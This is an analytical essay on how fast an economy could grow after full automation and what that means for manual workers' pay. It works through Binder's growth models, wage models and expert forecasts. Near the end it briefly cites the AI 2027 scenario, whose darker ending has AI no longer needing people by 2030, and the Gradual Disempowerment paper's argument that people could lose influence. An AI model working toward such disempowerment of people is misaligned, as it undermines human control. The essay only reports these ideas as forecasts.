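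Energy is the most important natural limit. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the world's oil. Leaving out construction delays and consumption, the round-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 if nuclear power replaced fossil fuels, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage was far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high with today's batteries.

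The result doesn't depend much on using American data. In a simpler version of the model, Binder found an average rate of 0.54 across 16 advanced economies, including the United States, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. He set aside unreliable results for Ireland and the United Kingdom. He could not find suitable data for China, which makes most of the world's robots, but expects the rate there to be somewhat higher because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

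All of these rates are far above anything in the historical record. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an online discussion of AI and growth, cites South Korea, where physical capital grew at about 13.2% a year, doubling every five and a half years. By comparison, a rate of 0.59 compounds to about 80% a year. South Korea's record does not refute the model, because South Korea still needed workers.

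### Starting from today's economy

The United States could not grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too few of the goods that such growth requires. Machinery is 1.1% of its output today, about a sixteenth of the share in the fastest-growing mix. Suppose 120 of the invented economy's 150 machines were generators, mostly supplying homes, and 30 were in factories. The factories would make 30 machines a year, but 15 of these would replace worn-out ones, so growth would start at 10% instead of 57%.

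Binder's simplest model of the transition has investors put a fixed share of the old economy's output into a new, fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Let K be the new sector's capital, Y the old economy's yearly output, s the share invested and g the von Neumann rate. The new sector's capital then grows by gK + sY a year. Starting from nothing, it reaches

K = (sY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

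after t years. Let k be the amount of capital the present economy uses per dollar of yearly output. The new sector has as much capital as the old one when K = kY. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gk/s).

About 13% of US output goes into structures, equipment and housing, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit on s. With round values of g = 0.6 and k = 3, gk/s is 1.8/0.13, or 13.8. Adding 1 gives 14.8, whose natural logarithm is 2.7. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 4.5 years, close to Binder's figure of about five.

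Investing far less would delay the doubling relatively little, because most of the growth comes from the new sector's own reinvestment. Cutting s from 13% of output to 0.1% lengthens the wait given by the formula from 4.5 years to 12.5. The wait is more sensitive to a proportional change in the growth rate. Halving g to 0.3, with s still at 13%, lengthens it to almost seven years.

The formula slightly overestimates how long the new sector would take to match the old economy's output. At a growth rate of 0.6, three dollars of capital in the new sector would yield $1.80 of new capital a year, while the same amount in the old economy yields one dollar of output. The new sector would therefore match the old economy's output after about 3.6 years, before it matched the old economy's capital.

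### Energy and robots in the transition

Binder also built a more detailed model with 71 industries. A planner decides how much each industry produces and invests, while consumption stays at today's level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities take the longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs it.

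| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's level | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, present working hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing cost money, present working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing cost money, round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These times are too short, because in the model new factories and power stations start work as soon as somebody pays for them. Keeping consumption fixed also becomes unrealistic. In the round-the-clock case, the share of output reinvested passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, while people get no richer. Binder accepts that no real economy would do this for long.

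He therefore adds construction delays and limits on saving. If the economy invests at most half its output and new capital takes six months to start operating, the first doubling of energy takes 4.3 years instead of 2.4, and the second takes another 2.3. Under most of the combinations he considers plausible, the first doubling takes four to five years. With 30% saving and a one-year delay, it takes almost seven years.

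Reusing old buildings and machines speeds up growth very little. Binder's model lets the planner dismantle existing capital and recover its components, but this brings the doubling of energy forward by a few months at most. Most buildings are still in use, and many are houses, which can't be used to make steel. Conversion could help robot makers more than the economy as a whole, because robot production needs far less capital than the energy system does, and car plants are reasonably well suited to it.

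In this model, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million by year four, and to hundreds of millions by year eight if industry runs round the clock. Binder assumes that each robot works almost continuously and replaces about four full-time workers, so 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, and McKinsey estimates that physical work takes up 35% of working hours, equivalent to about 56 million jobs. On these assumptions, there would be enough robots to do the work of American manual workers within about four years, if the robots' owners were willing to use them in existing jobs.

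The planner sends most of the new robots to mines, building sites and machine factories, where they contribute most to growth. Care homes and restaurants might have to wait until robots are so plentiful that industry bids less for them.

Worldwide, about 333 million robots could replace a billion manual workers on the assumptions used earlier. If output doubled every year after a demand shock, factories would build them in about eight years. Binder's model gives a similar date, but this is only weak confirmation, because in both calculations output roughly doubles each year once expansion is under way, and an error in that rate would affect both.

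### What the models take for granted

Binder's model starts when the technology for full automation exists, with robots that can do every physical task in industry and cost $30,000. This leaves out the parts of the lag that have caused the most trouble in robot trials, reliable control and durable bodies. Binder thinks an AI that could do all remote work would solve these problems quickly. If solving them took five years, his four-year doubling would end nine years after AGI arrived, unless companies had started building early.

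A shortage of one essential part might also not show up in the model. Binder estimates the inputs for robots by averaging those of four broad industries: machinery, electronics, motor vehicles and electrical equipment. These averages don't separate out precision reducers, so the model can't capture the limit that Denain and Rivière found at about 500,000 humanoids a year. More spending would eventually create more reducer factories, but a table of industry purchases doesn't include the time it takes to train machinists or get a new gearbox approved.

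Readers raised the same objection about advanced computer chips, which depend on a few extremely complicated machines with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of total capital and producers can compensate for long lead times by expanding more. He conceded that he might have missed a chip bottleneck because it was hidden inside a larger industry. His reply is stronger for growth over a decade than for the first few years, when extra money may not buy a machine any sooner.

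Assuming 2017 methods probably makes the estimate of long-run growth too low. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that better-chosen methods would raise the growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. Factories without people would not need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with cabs. Their owners could also use cheap equipment that wore out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years would spend almost all its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. They might also return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which would be an advantage if robot labour were almost free.

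The historical data also weaken the case for automatic acceleration. Binder finds that the US economy's von Neumann rate has more than halved over the past seven decades, even though technology improved enormously. Labour was expensive, so companies used more capital to save it. If the speed of reproducing capital became the main limit on growth, they might well try to increase it, but past experience curves do not show that they would succeed.

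Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose capital would grow at rate r without delays, but new capital takes T years to start work. The actual growth rate g then satisfies g = r·e^(−gT). With a six-month delay, g is about 0.59 when r is 0.8, and doubling r to 1.6 raises g only to about 0.98. Better production methods would therefore speed up growth less if concrete still took as long to set and towns still took as long to approve a site.

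### Planners, permits and unwilling neighbours

Unlike a planner who knows which industries to expand, real investors can build factories that turn out to be useless. They might also hold back for fear that the boom would end before they recovered their money. Binder expects enormous profits to attract capital anyway, and writes that investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. This seems plausible, but the higher prices could provoke opposition from the households and businesses paying them.

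The model can represent permits and local opposition as longer construction delays. In Binder's round-the-clock case, an average delay of two years for buildings and about five weeks for equipment reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.48. Builders buy materials gradually, so a two-year average delay corresponds to a project that takes about four years. Even with these delays, an economy that reinvested everything would double in under a year and a half, which is extremely fast by present standards.

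A refusal differs from a delay because the power station never gets built. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, claims roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. The 2017 data include the costs of the rules that US companies already followed, but they don't show how voters would respond to several times as many mines, power lines and factories, most of them employing nobody.

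Binder replies that companies would move to a more permissive state or country, and that governments would fear falling behind. If production doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as a rival. Stopping the expansion everywhere would require every country to keep an agreement that became more tempting to break over time. This is good reason to doubt that a permanent worldwide ban would hold. It is less convincing about the first decade, because a few large countries make most of the world's robots, chips and machine tools and could delay the start by restricting them.

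Slow adoption could also add years to the lag. Binder expects companies to adopt AI workers faster than they adopted earlier machines because AI workers would adapt to the company, but this argument fits software better than robots. Before dismissing its last electrician, a factory would probably want several years of evidence that robots could handle any fault.

### Economists' objections and Binder's replies

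The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that the slowest-improving tasks limit total output. They call these tasks weak links, because production needs all of them and doing more of one cannot easily make up for another. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Yet if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Better machines raised output mostly when companies also used them for more tasks.

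Suppose each product needs two tasks that initially take equal time, and a fixed group of workers divides its hours between them. Speeding up one task a thousandfold at most doubles output, because the other still takes as long as before. This limit disappears only when machines can do both tasks.

Binder's growth rates assume full automation, which removes every weak link, so Jones and Tonetti's evidence makes that assumption more important but does not contradict the rates. If displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, as Binder expects, output could still grow 20-fold with people doing one task in 20, or threefold with people doing a third of tasks. In his 71-industry model, energy output would take roughly six to nine years to grow 20-fold and three to six years to triple, not counting construction delays or limits on saving. Engineers would have that long to automate the remaining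 tasks.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the US policy institute Foundation for American Innovation, argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on AK models, in which returns to capital never diminish. That assumption is clearly wrong for an economy with a fixed workforce, but more reasonable when machines can also produce the labour, though land and raw materials would still be fixed. Binder answers part of this objection by estimating the cost of poorer mineral deposits. He finds that mining is such a small part of output that even large cost increases have little effect, with oil as the main exception.

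Another objection, known as cost disease, is that people will spend a growing share of their income on services that machines cannot or should not provide. Suppose people always spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on human services. If goods output rises 16-fold and services output stays the same, a standard measure of total output rises only fourfold (16 to the power of one-half). An economy could therefore have an industrial explosion while its GDP grew much more slowly.

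Binder accepts that human services would become relatively expensive, but replies that this does not stop factories from multiplying. He measures physical output because it determines how many houses, robots and weapons a country can make. Economists and AI researchers sometimes disagree only because they are forecasting different quantities. Tom Davidson's earlier work for Open Philanthropy defined explosive growth as a 30% yearly rise in gross world product, which measures value. Someone could forecast slow growth in value and still expect the number of robots to rise rapidly.

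Binder also rejects the objection that growth at the technological frontier requires new ideas, which are becoming harder to find. In his calculation, growth comes from making more copies of existing machines and needs no new ideas beyond those required for full automation.

Some readers asked who would buy so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, which would absorb over three doublings of output. Another reader suggested that arms races could absorb any amount. Demand therefore seems unlikely to stop the early expansion, though it could determine whether robots build homes or weapons.

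### From possible to likely

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post about Binder's work, accepts that an industrial explosion is possible but argues that the analyses provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair because the model's best-supported inputs are records of what American industries bought and owned in 2017. There are no such records for the inputs that matter most for a forecast, which are when robots will be able to do nearly all industrial work, how reliable they will be, and how much of their output people will choose to reinvest.

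Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right. But his calculations greatly weaken one argument for a lag of several decades, which is that factories, mines and power stations cannot multiply quickly even with unlimited labour. Anyone who still expects such a long lag needs another reason, such as robots continuing to fail at a large share of manual jobs or governments refusing to let them be built.

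## What wage models say about human labour while robots are scarce

Manual workers could earn considerably more once AI does all remote work, as long as robots remain scarce. AI would make engineering, planning and administration cheap, but production would still depend on people who can build, carry and repair. But displaced office workers would compete for the same jobs, and pay could fall if they arrived faster than employers could equip them. Economists disagree about which effect would be stronger, largely because nobody has directly measured how easily remote work can replace work done in person.

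### Output when AI does only remote work

Matthew Barnett built a simple model of this period for Epoch AI, using his estimate that 34% of job tasks are remote. It combines remote labour, R, with in-person labour, N:

Y = A·[α·R^ρ + (1 − α)·N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is technology and α is the weight on remote work. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the scarcer kind becomes a bottleneck.

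Barnett illustrates the difference with two industries. Machines made food plentiful, but food is a poor substitute for other goods, so farming shrank to 1–2% of US output. When power looms made cloth cheap in Britain's Industrial Revolution, the textile industry grew as a share of the economy.

His pessimistic case sets σ at 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. The result is easy to work out by hand if A and today's values of R, N and Y are all 1:

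1. The formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N).
2. AI makes remote labour practically unlimited, so 0.34/R shrinks to zero and Y = N/0.66.
3. Suppose 34 of every 100 workers had remote jobs and half of them, 17 people, move to in-person work. The in-person workforce grows from 66 to 83, so N is 83/66, or 1.26.
4. Output is 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9 times today's level.

If none of the displaced workers moved, output would be 1.5 times today's level, and if they all did, it would be 2.3 times.

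Barnett considers this case much too conservative. He finds σ = 10 more likely, which would make the economy more than ten times larger if AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000. With a hundredfold increase, the formula gives about 31 times today's output. He estimates that running ten billion digital workers would take the equivalent of about 250 million Nvidia H100 AI chips.

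Barnett estimates output, not pay, but the same formula determines both. In a competitive market, in-person pay changes by a factor of (Y/N)^(1/σ), where Y is the factor by which output grows, N is the factor by which in-person labour grows, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person labour. The table assumes that there is 100 times as much remote labour, that half of the displaced workers move to in-person jobs, and that in-person workers initially receive 66% of output.

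| Elasticity (σ) | Output | Pay of each in-person worker | In-person workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9x | 2.3x | 99% |
| 2 | 17x | 3.7x | 18% |
| 4 | 26x | 2.1x | 7% |
| 10 | 31x | 1.4x | 4% |

In-person pay rises least in the case in the table where output grows most. With σ at 10, growth hardly depends on in-person work, so in-person pay rises 40% while output increases 31-fold. With σ at 0.5, output slightly less than doubles, but almost all of it goes to in-person workers.

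In-person pay rises in every row, as it must under this formula when AI multiplies remote labour this much. The formula leaves out tools, vehicles, buildings and land, so people who move into in-person work never have to share them with those already doing it.

### Evidence from the pandemic and from skilled workers

Barnett favours a high elasticity partly because of evidence from the Covid pandemic. US output fell by about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, while roughly a third of workers switched to working from home. He argues that output would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting his formula to US data since 2008 gives a σ of 12.9, though he warns that the exact figure is unreliable.

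The pandemic is weak evidence for this purpose. Accountants who worked from home were doing the same job as before, and remote work didn't replace anybody's physical labour. Nurses, lorry drivers and power station staff kept going to work, so the economy never had to manage without them.

Barnett acknowledges that many jobs may have been suitable for remote work all along, but replies that automating them would raise output enormously either way. He may be right about output, but the effect on pay depends heavily on how well remote work substitutes for in-person work. The remaining in-person workers become scarce and valuable if it is a poor substitute, but gain much less if it is a good one.

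His other evidence is a review of 682 estimates, from 72 studies, of how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. Most of the estimates were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested a true value nearer 4. But skilled work and remote work are different categories, since surgeons work in person and many remote call-centre jobs require no degree. The studies also covered ordinary changes in the workforce, which may reveal little about a hundredfold increase in one kind of labour.

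Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a much lower elasticity of 0.6. They also rely on a proxy, how easily US manufacturers substitute machines for workers, and acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence work. Kording told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff" until people move into cyberspace.

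A low elasticity seems the safer assumption for the first few years after AI masters remote work, because companies and customers would need time to change what they make and buy. Over a longer period, people could replace more in-person services with virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity and weaken the position of in-person workers.

### Scarcity against crowding

The production function from the discussion of economic irrelevance, Y = A·L^a·K^b, can be used to estimate roughly how much crowding could lower pay. If a is two-thirds and the amount of equipment stays fixed, pay falls by about 7% when half of the 34 displaced workers move into in-person work, which raises that workforce from 66 to 83. If all 34 move, pay falls by 13%. Both losses are much smaller than the gains in the table.

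Newcomers would not spread evenly across in-person jobs, however. A displaced accountant could start delivering parcels within days but would need years to qualify as an electrician. If all 17 newcomers went into jobs that made up a fifth of in-person work, the number of people in those jobs would more than double and their pay would fall by about 24%. Pay could therefore fall for cleaners and warehouse staff while rising in licensed trades, where workers would still be scarce.

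Kording and Marinescu model both effects together, using a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, and workers move between them until pay is equal. Automating intelligence tasks raises output, which pushes pay up, but it also sends workers into the physical sector, which pushes pay down. The physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching, so it offers displaced workers more than manual jobs.

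The model's equations and baseline values imply that pay first rises to about a third above its starting level, then falls to about 8% above it by the time AI does every intelligence task. This pattern depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Two of the model's weights were chosen to illustrate a rise followed by a fall, and raising the weight on the physical sector from 0.2 to 0.35 removes the fall.

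The baseline also holds the amount of AI and physical equipment constant. Doubling the equipment raises the peak, because newcomers have more to work with. If AI capital doubles every six months, or even every 24, pay no longer falls. At the slower rate, however, pay still falls if virtual products can easily replace physical ones, which makes this combination the riskiest for manual workers in the model.

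Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier result for a sudden burst of automation. They simulate an economy where machines quickly become able to do a large share of tasks, as AI might with office work, while a long tail of harder tasks remains. In the simulation, wages collapse early and start to recover only around the ninth year.

Pay collapses because there isn't enough capital for all the tasks that machines could do. Some people have to keep doing those tasks, so workers in general can earn no more than the machines would. This happens when the ratio of automatable tasks to other tasks exceeds capital per worker.

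The simulation starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines that can do 61% of tasks. If capital stayed fixed, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of tasks, because the ratio of automated to remaining tasks (82/18) would then about equal the amount of capital per worker. Pay would be about 64% below its starting level at that point. If automation stopped at 90%, the economy would need nine units of capital per worker before pay could recover, almost twice the starting amount.

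Korinek and Suh's main model assumes that capital can move freely between automated tasks. It therefore fits the lag between white-collar and physical automation poorly, since a data centre can't do the work of a van. In another version of their model, each task needs its own capital. Pay falls while companies accumulate the new machines, then rises once the machines have taken over the task and everybody has moved to other work. They have computing power in mind, but robots would probably have a similar effect. The first robots would earn about as much as the workers they replaced, and workers' pay would fall as the number of robots grew. It would recover only if people still had other work to do.

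### Sudden and gradual losses

In Restrepo's model, how wages change depends on whether AI ability or computing power is scarce. If computing power is plentiful but AI cannot yet do a particular task, people with the relevant skill can earn a high premium, which vanishes suddenly when AI masters the last task they can do. If AI has the ability but computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and pay changes smoothly.

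Restrepo's model covers physical work by treating computing power and energy as a bundle that runs machines. A shortage of robots would then resemble a shortage of computing power. Electricians' pay would be more likely to fall gradually, over several years of robot production, than to collapse as soon as an AI learned to wire a house.

He also finds that total wages would never fall below their pre-AGI level. Workers could set up a zone without AGI and work as before, so the wider economy must pay them at least as much in total, though individual workers could still lose out. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In practice, workers in such a zone would also need land, tools and materials, and AI's owners could outbid them for these. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers need capital, which is why their pay can collapse.

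Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, splits Restrepo's tasks into cognitive and physical ones. In his example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Between those two points, workers receive half of all income. Their share stays constant because Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between cognitive and physical work.

The 80-year gap comes from two other assumptions: that physical tasks need ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones, and that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. The assumed difference in computing needs also looks far too large, since Physical Intelligence controls its robots with a model of fewer than five billion parameters. Bara's example shows how physical work could sustain workers' incomes, but it is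 poor evidence of how long that would last.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) also separates cognitive from manual labour, and gives each person an advantage in one of them. It assumes that AI complements manual workers more than cognitive workers, so the extra pay for cognitive work shrinks as AI spreads. This doesn't by itself mean that manual workers earn more than before.

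### People working under AI direction

While robots are scarce, the AI-directed human labour that Davidson and Hadshar describe could also make manual workers more productive. An AI watching through a worker's camera and speaking through an earpiece could notice that a pipe is the wrong size before the worker fits it, or send a crew to another part of the site while concrete sets.

They estimate a roughly tenfold rise in physical output by multiplying 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from extra manual workers. They base the first factor partly on US labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, and partly on studies within firms, which suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.

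The product of the three factors is 12, rounded to 10. The first two factors probably overlap because successful firms attract good workers, so some of the advantage may be counted twice. If each factor produced only half the expected gain, the total would be 1.5 × 2 × 1.5, or 4.5.

The third factor depends heavily on the country. McKinsey estimates that physical work takes up 35% of US working hours, so moving everyone else into it would multiply the manual workforce by 2.9. A doubling is conceivable there. In a country where 80% of people already do manual work, the manual workforce could grow to at most 1.25 times its current size. These calculations leave out the equipment the new workers would need.

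Higher output per worker would not guarantee higher pay. If each worker could produce ten times as much but customers wanted only five times as much, employers would need half the labour. Good instructions would also reduce the value of experience. If a former bookkeeper following instructions through an earpiece could do most of an electrician's job, the electrician's pay would depend more on licensing rules than on skill.

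Using AI to direct human workers could also shorten the period when their labour is needed. Cameras on millions of workers would record how people handle unfamiliar objects and correct mistakes, and companies could use those recordings to train robots. The recordings would not capture touch, but they would cover far more situations than the data from today's teleoperation centres.

### What a robot costs per hour

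Once a robot can do a job as well as a person, its hourly cost sets an eventual ceiling on pay:

Hourly cost = (purchase price + lifetime repairs)/(lifetime working hours) + electricity + computing

Todd assumes a $10,000 robot that works without stopping for three years, or 26,280 hours. The purchase price comes to $0.38 an hour. Repairs costing a third of the price each year double this to $0.76. The robot draws 0.3 kilowatts, so electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour adds $0.03, for a total of $0.79.

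Computing could cost another $10 an hour at first, based on the price of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Todd expects AI to become about three times as efficient each year, which would cut this to roughly one cent after six years. His claim that a robot would eventually cost under $1 an hour follows from his assumptions.

The result is sensitive to the robot's price and the hours it works. The table keeps Todd's assumptions about the robot's three-year life, repair rate and electricity cost, and leaves out the cost of computing.

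| Purchase price | Non-stop | 120 hours a week | 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.79 | $1.10 | $3.24 |
| $30,000 | $2.31 | $3.24 | $9.65 |
| $65,000 | $4.98 | $6.97 | $20.86 |
| $100,000 | $7.64 | $10.71 | $32.08 |

Only one combination is below $1. The 120-hour week is the three-shift schedule used earlier to estimate how many robots the world would need, and $65,000 is roughly what customers paid in early 2026 for humanoids to do production work. The last column probably overstates the cost for small businesses, because a robot that works less should last longer and need fewer repairs.

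Todd's $10,000 price depends on his assumption that costs fall 20% with each doubling of production. He notes that the fall has ranged from 5% to 40% in other industries. If costs fell only 10% per doubling, a robot that started at $100,000 would still cost about $35,000 after ten doublings.

Human supervision could add as much to a robot's hourly cost as everything else combined. In the earlier reliability example, one person could look after 21 robots with a 99% success rate. If that person cost $20 an hour, supervision would add $0.95 to each robot's hourly cost. At a 99.9% success rate, it would add about $0.10. A total hourly cost below $1 is plausible for cheap, reliable robots in a mature industry, but very unlikely for the first useful ones.

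Robots could threaten manual workers in rich countries without being very cheap. A $30,000 robot working three shifts would cost $3.24 an hour, excluding computing and supervision, which is about a quarter of what the lowest-paid US labourers earn. Where manual workers earn $2 an hour, the same robot would cost more than a worker.

Robot costs cap human wages only once robots are plentiful, because the owners of scarce robots can charge whatever customers will bid. Slow robot production would therefore protect workers' wages even after the technology was ready.

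### Bargaining power after human labour

People who do essential work have power because they can refuse to do it. During the lag, a strike by electricians or lorry drivers could still stop production, though a large pool of displaced office workers would make strikers easier to replace. Workers would lose this power once robots could do all essential work.

Binder expects this to change politics as well as pay. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers funded by oil can ignore their people, and often do. Full automation could put every government in that position, with machines supplying the revenue and most of the military power.

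The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but oil does not determine how a country is governed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. However, Norway still needed its people to staff its schools, ports and army, so it never faced the situation Binder describes.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI replaces workers, losing influence in one area can speed up losses in the others, for instance when companies that no longer need employees lobby for rules that suit their machines.

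People could still have good incomes without wages. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. In Barnett's optimistic case, a 5% tax on income that goes to AI would raise about one and a half times today's entire output. In his pessimistic case, AI's owners receive less than 1% of output, so support for unemployed office workers would have to come largely from manual workers' higher pay.

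Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that this could keep wages growing but would eventually give up almost all of the output that full automation would make possible. Taxes and shared ownership would give up much less output, but they depend on laws that a government could later change. If Binder is right about bargaining power, people would find it easier to secure lasting ownership rights while production still depended on their labour.

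Demand for services performed by people could also sustain some wages. Korinek and Suh call work that society chooses to keep human, such as the work of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But people might stop insisting on a human judge if machines proved much fairer, or they might become unable to tell a robot from a person.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) also predicts a premium for work verifiably done by a person, but only for a limited number of workers. A singer might earn a good living because audiences want a human performer, but a strike by singers would not shut down a power station.

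## When experts expect each kind of automation

Few forecasters have given dates for automating both office work and physical labour. Their dates imply that physical labour will lag by anywhere from two or three years to several decades. Many well-known forecasts cover only cognitive work, and the largest series of surveys covers all work together, so subtracting one forecast's date from another's can be badly misleading.

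### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in top AI venues. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Other respondents answer a question about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them.

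The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%.

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date of 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported an average estimate of 122 years for the automation of all occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results for 2022 and 2023. The latest dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio.

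The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before OpenAI released o3 and the much stronger models that followed. They might give earlier dates today.

The first column of dates covers physical labour as well as office work. "Every task" includes wiring a house and lifting a patient, so anyone who expects machines to reach that level in 2042 also expects capable robots by then. The surveys' headline questions include no separate date for office work, so the 56-year gap between the columns is not an estimate of how long physical labour will lag behind office work.

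### Why the two dates are so far apart

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to have such machines and then leave them unused for several generations.

Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap. The two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Respondents asked about every task had to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, while those asked about every occupation did not. The latter group also began by estimating dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may make people consider difficulties they would overlook if asked only about "every task".

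The statistical method also affects the forecasts. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the year when an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability for a given year. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

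The shape of the curve fitted to experts' answers affects distant dates most. If someone puts the chance of full automation at only 20% by the latest year in the question, the date for a 50% chance has to come from the curve. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for automating every task and 2037 for automating every occupation. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 years for a 50% chance, so much of the difference comes from the distant future, where the answers are probably vaguest.

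### Forecasts that cover only cognitive work

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions). It defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in mainly non-physical work. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as a person, according to Jason Lee's Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The experts' median forecast for AGI is 2050.

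This date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of 80% for the chance that it does, and a median date of 2047 among the superforecasters. At 80%, the overall chance of AGI by a given year reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), so the panel's unconditional date would be somewhat later than 2050.

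If the forecasts are taken literally, the AI Impacts respondents expect machines to do every task, including physical ones, eight years before this panel expects AI to do non-physical work. The comparison shows how far apart two groups of experts can be on when the lag would start. It is no reason to think that robots will come first, because the definitions and the people differ.

Other forecasts put that date much earlier. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". The report doesn't define AGI, as Jason Lee points out, so nobody will be able to tell for certain whether the prediction came true. Of his ten predictions from the previous year, Benaich judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

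*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate AI research projects lasting months. The paper notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An AI that could run long research projects might still be unable to do many other remote jobs, and the forecast does not include a date for building robots.

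### The robots in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers published in early 2025, AI overtakes people at cognitive work during 2027. A fictional company called OpenBrain then converts car factories to make robots, and robot output rises toward a million a month in 2028. In the darker of the two endings, the AI no longer needs people by 2030. The scenario implies that the automation of physical work lags that of cognitive work by two to three years.

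A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière consider 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible three years after a demand shock, so the scenario reaches a higher rate in about a third of the time. Superhuman AI could speed up the design of robots and factories, but the initial supply of precision gearing would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The expansion of parts suppliers is probably the least believable step in the timetable.

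Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the researchers judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, and moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. At that speed, the progress they had expected to take 33 months, from early 2025 to the end of 2027, would take just over four years and end in the first half of 2029. The lag would start more than a year later, but its length would stay the same unless the robot forecast also changed.

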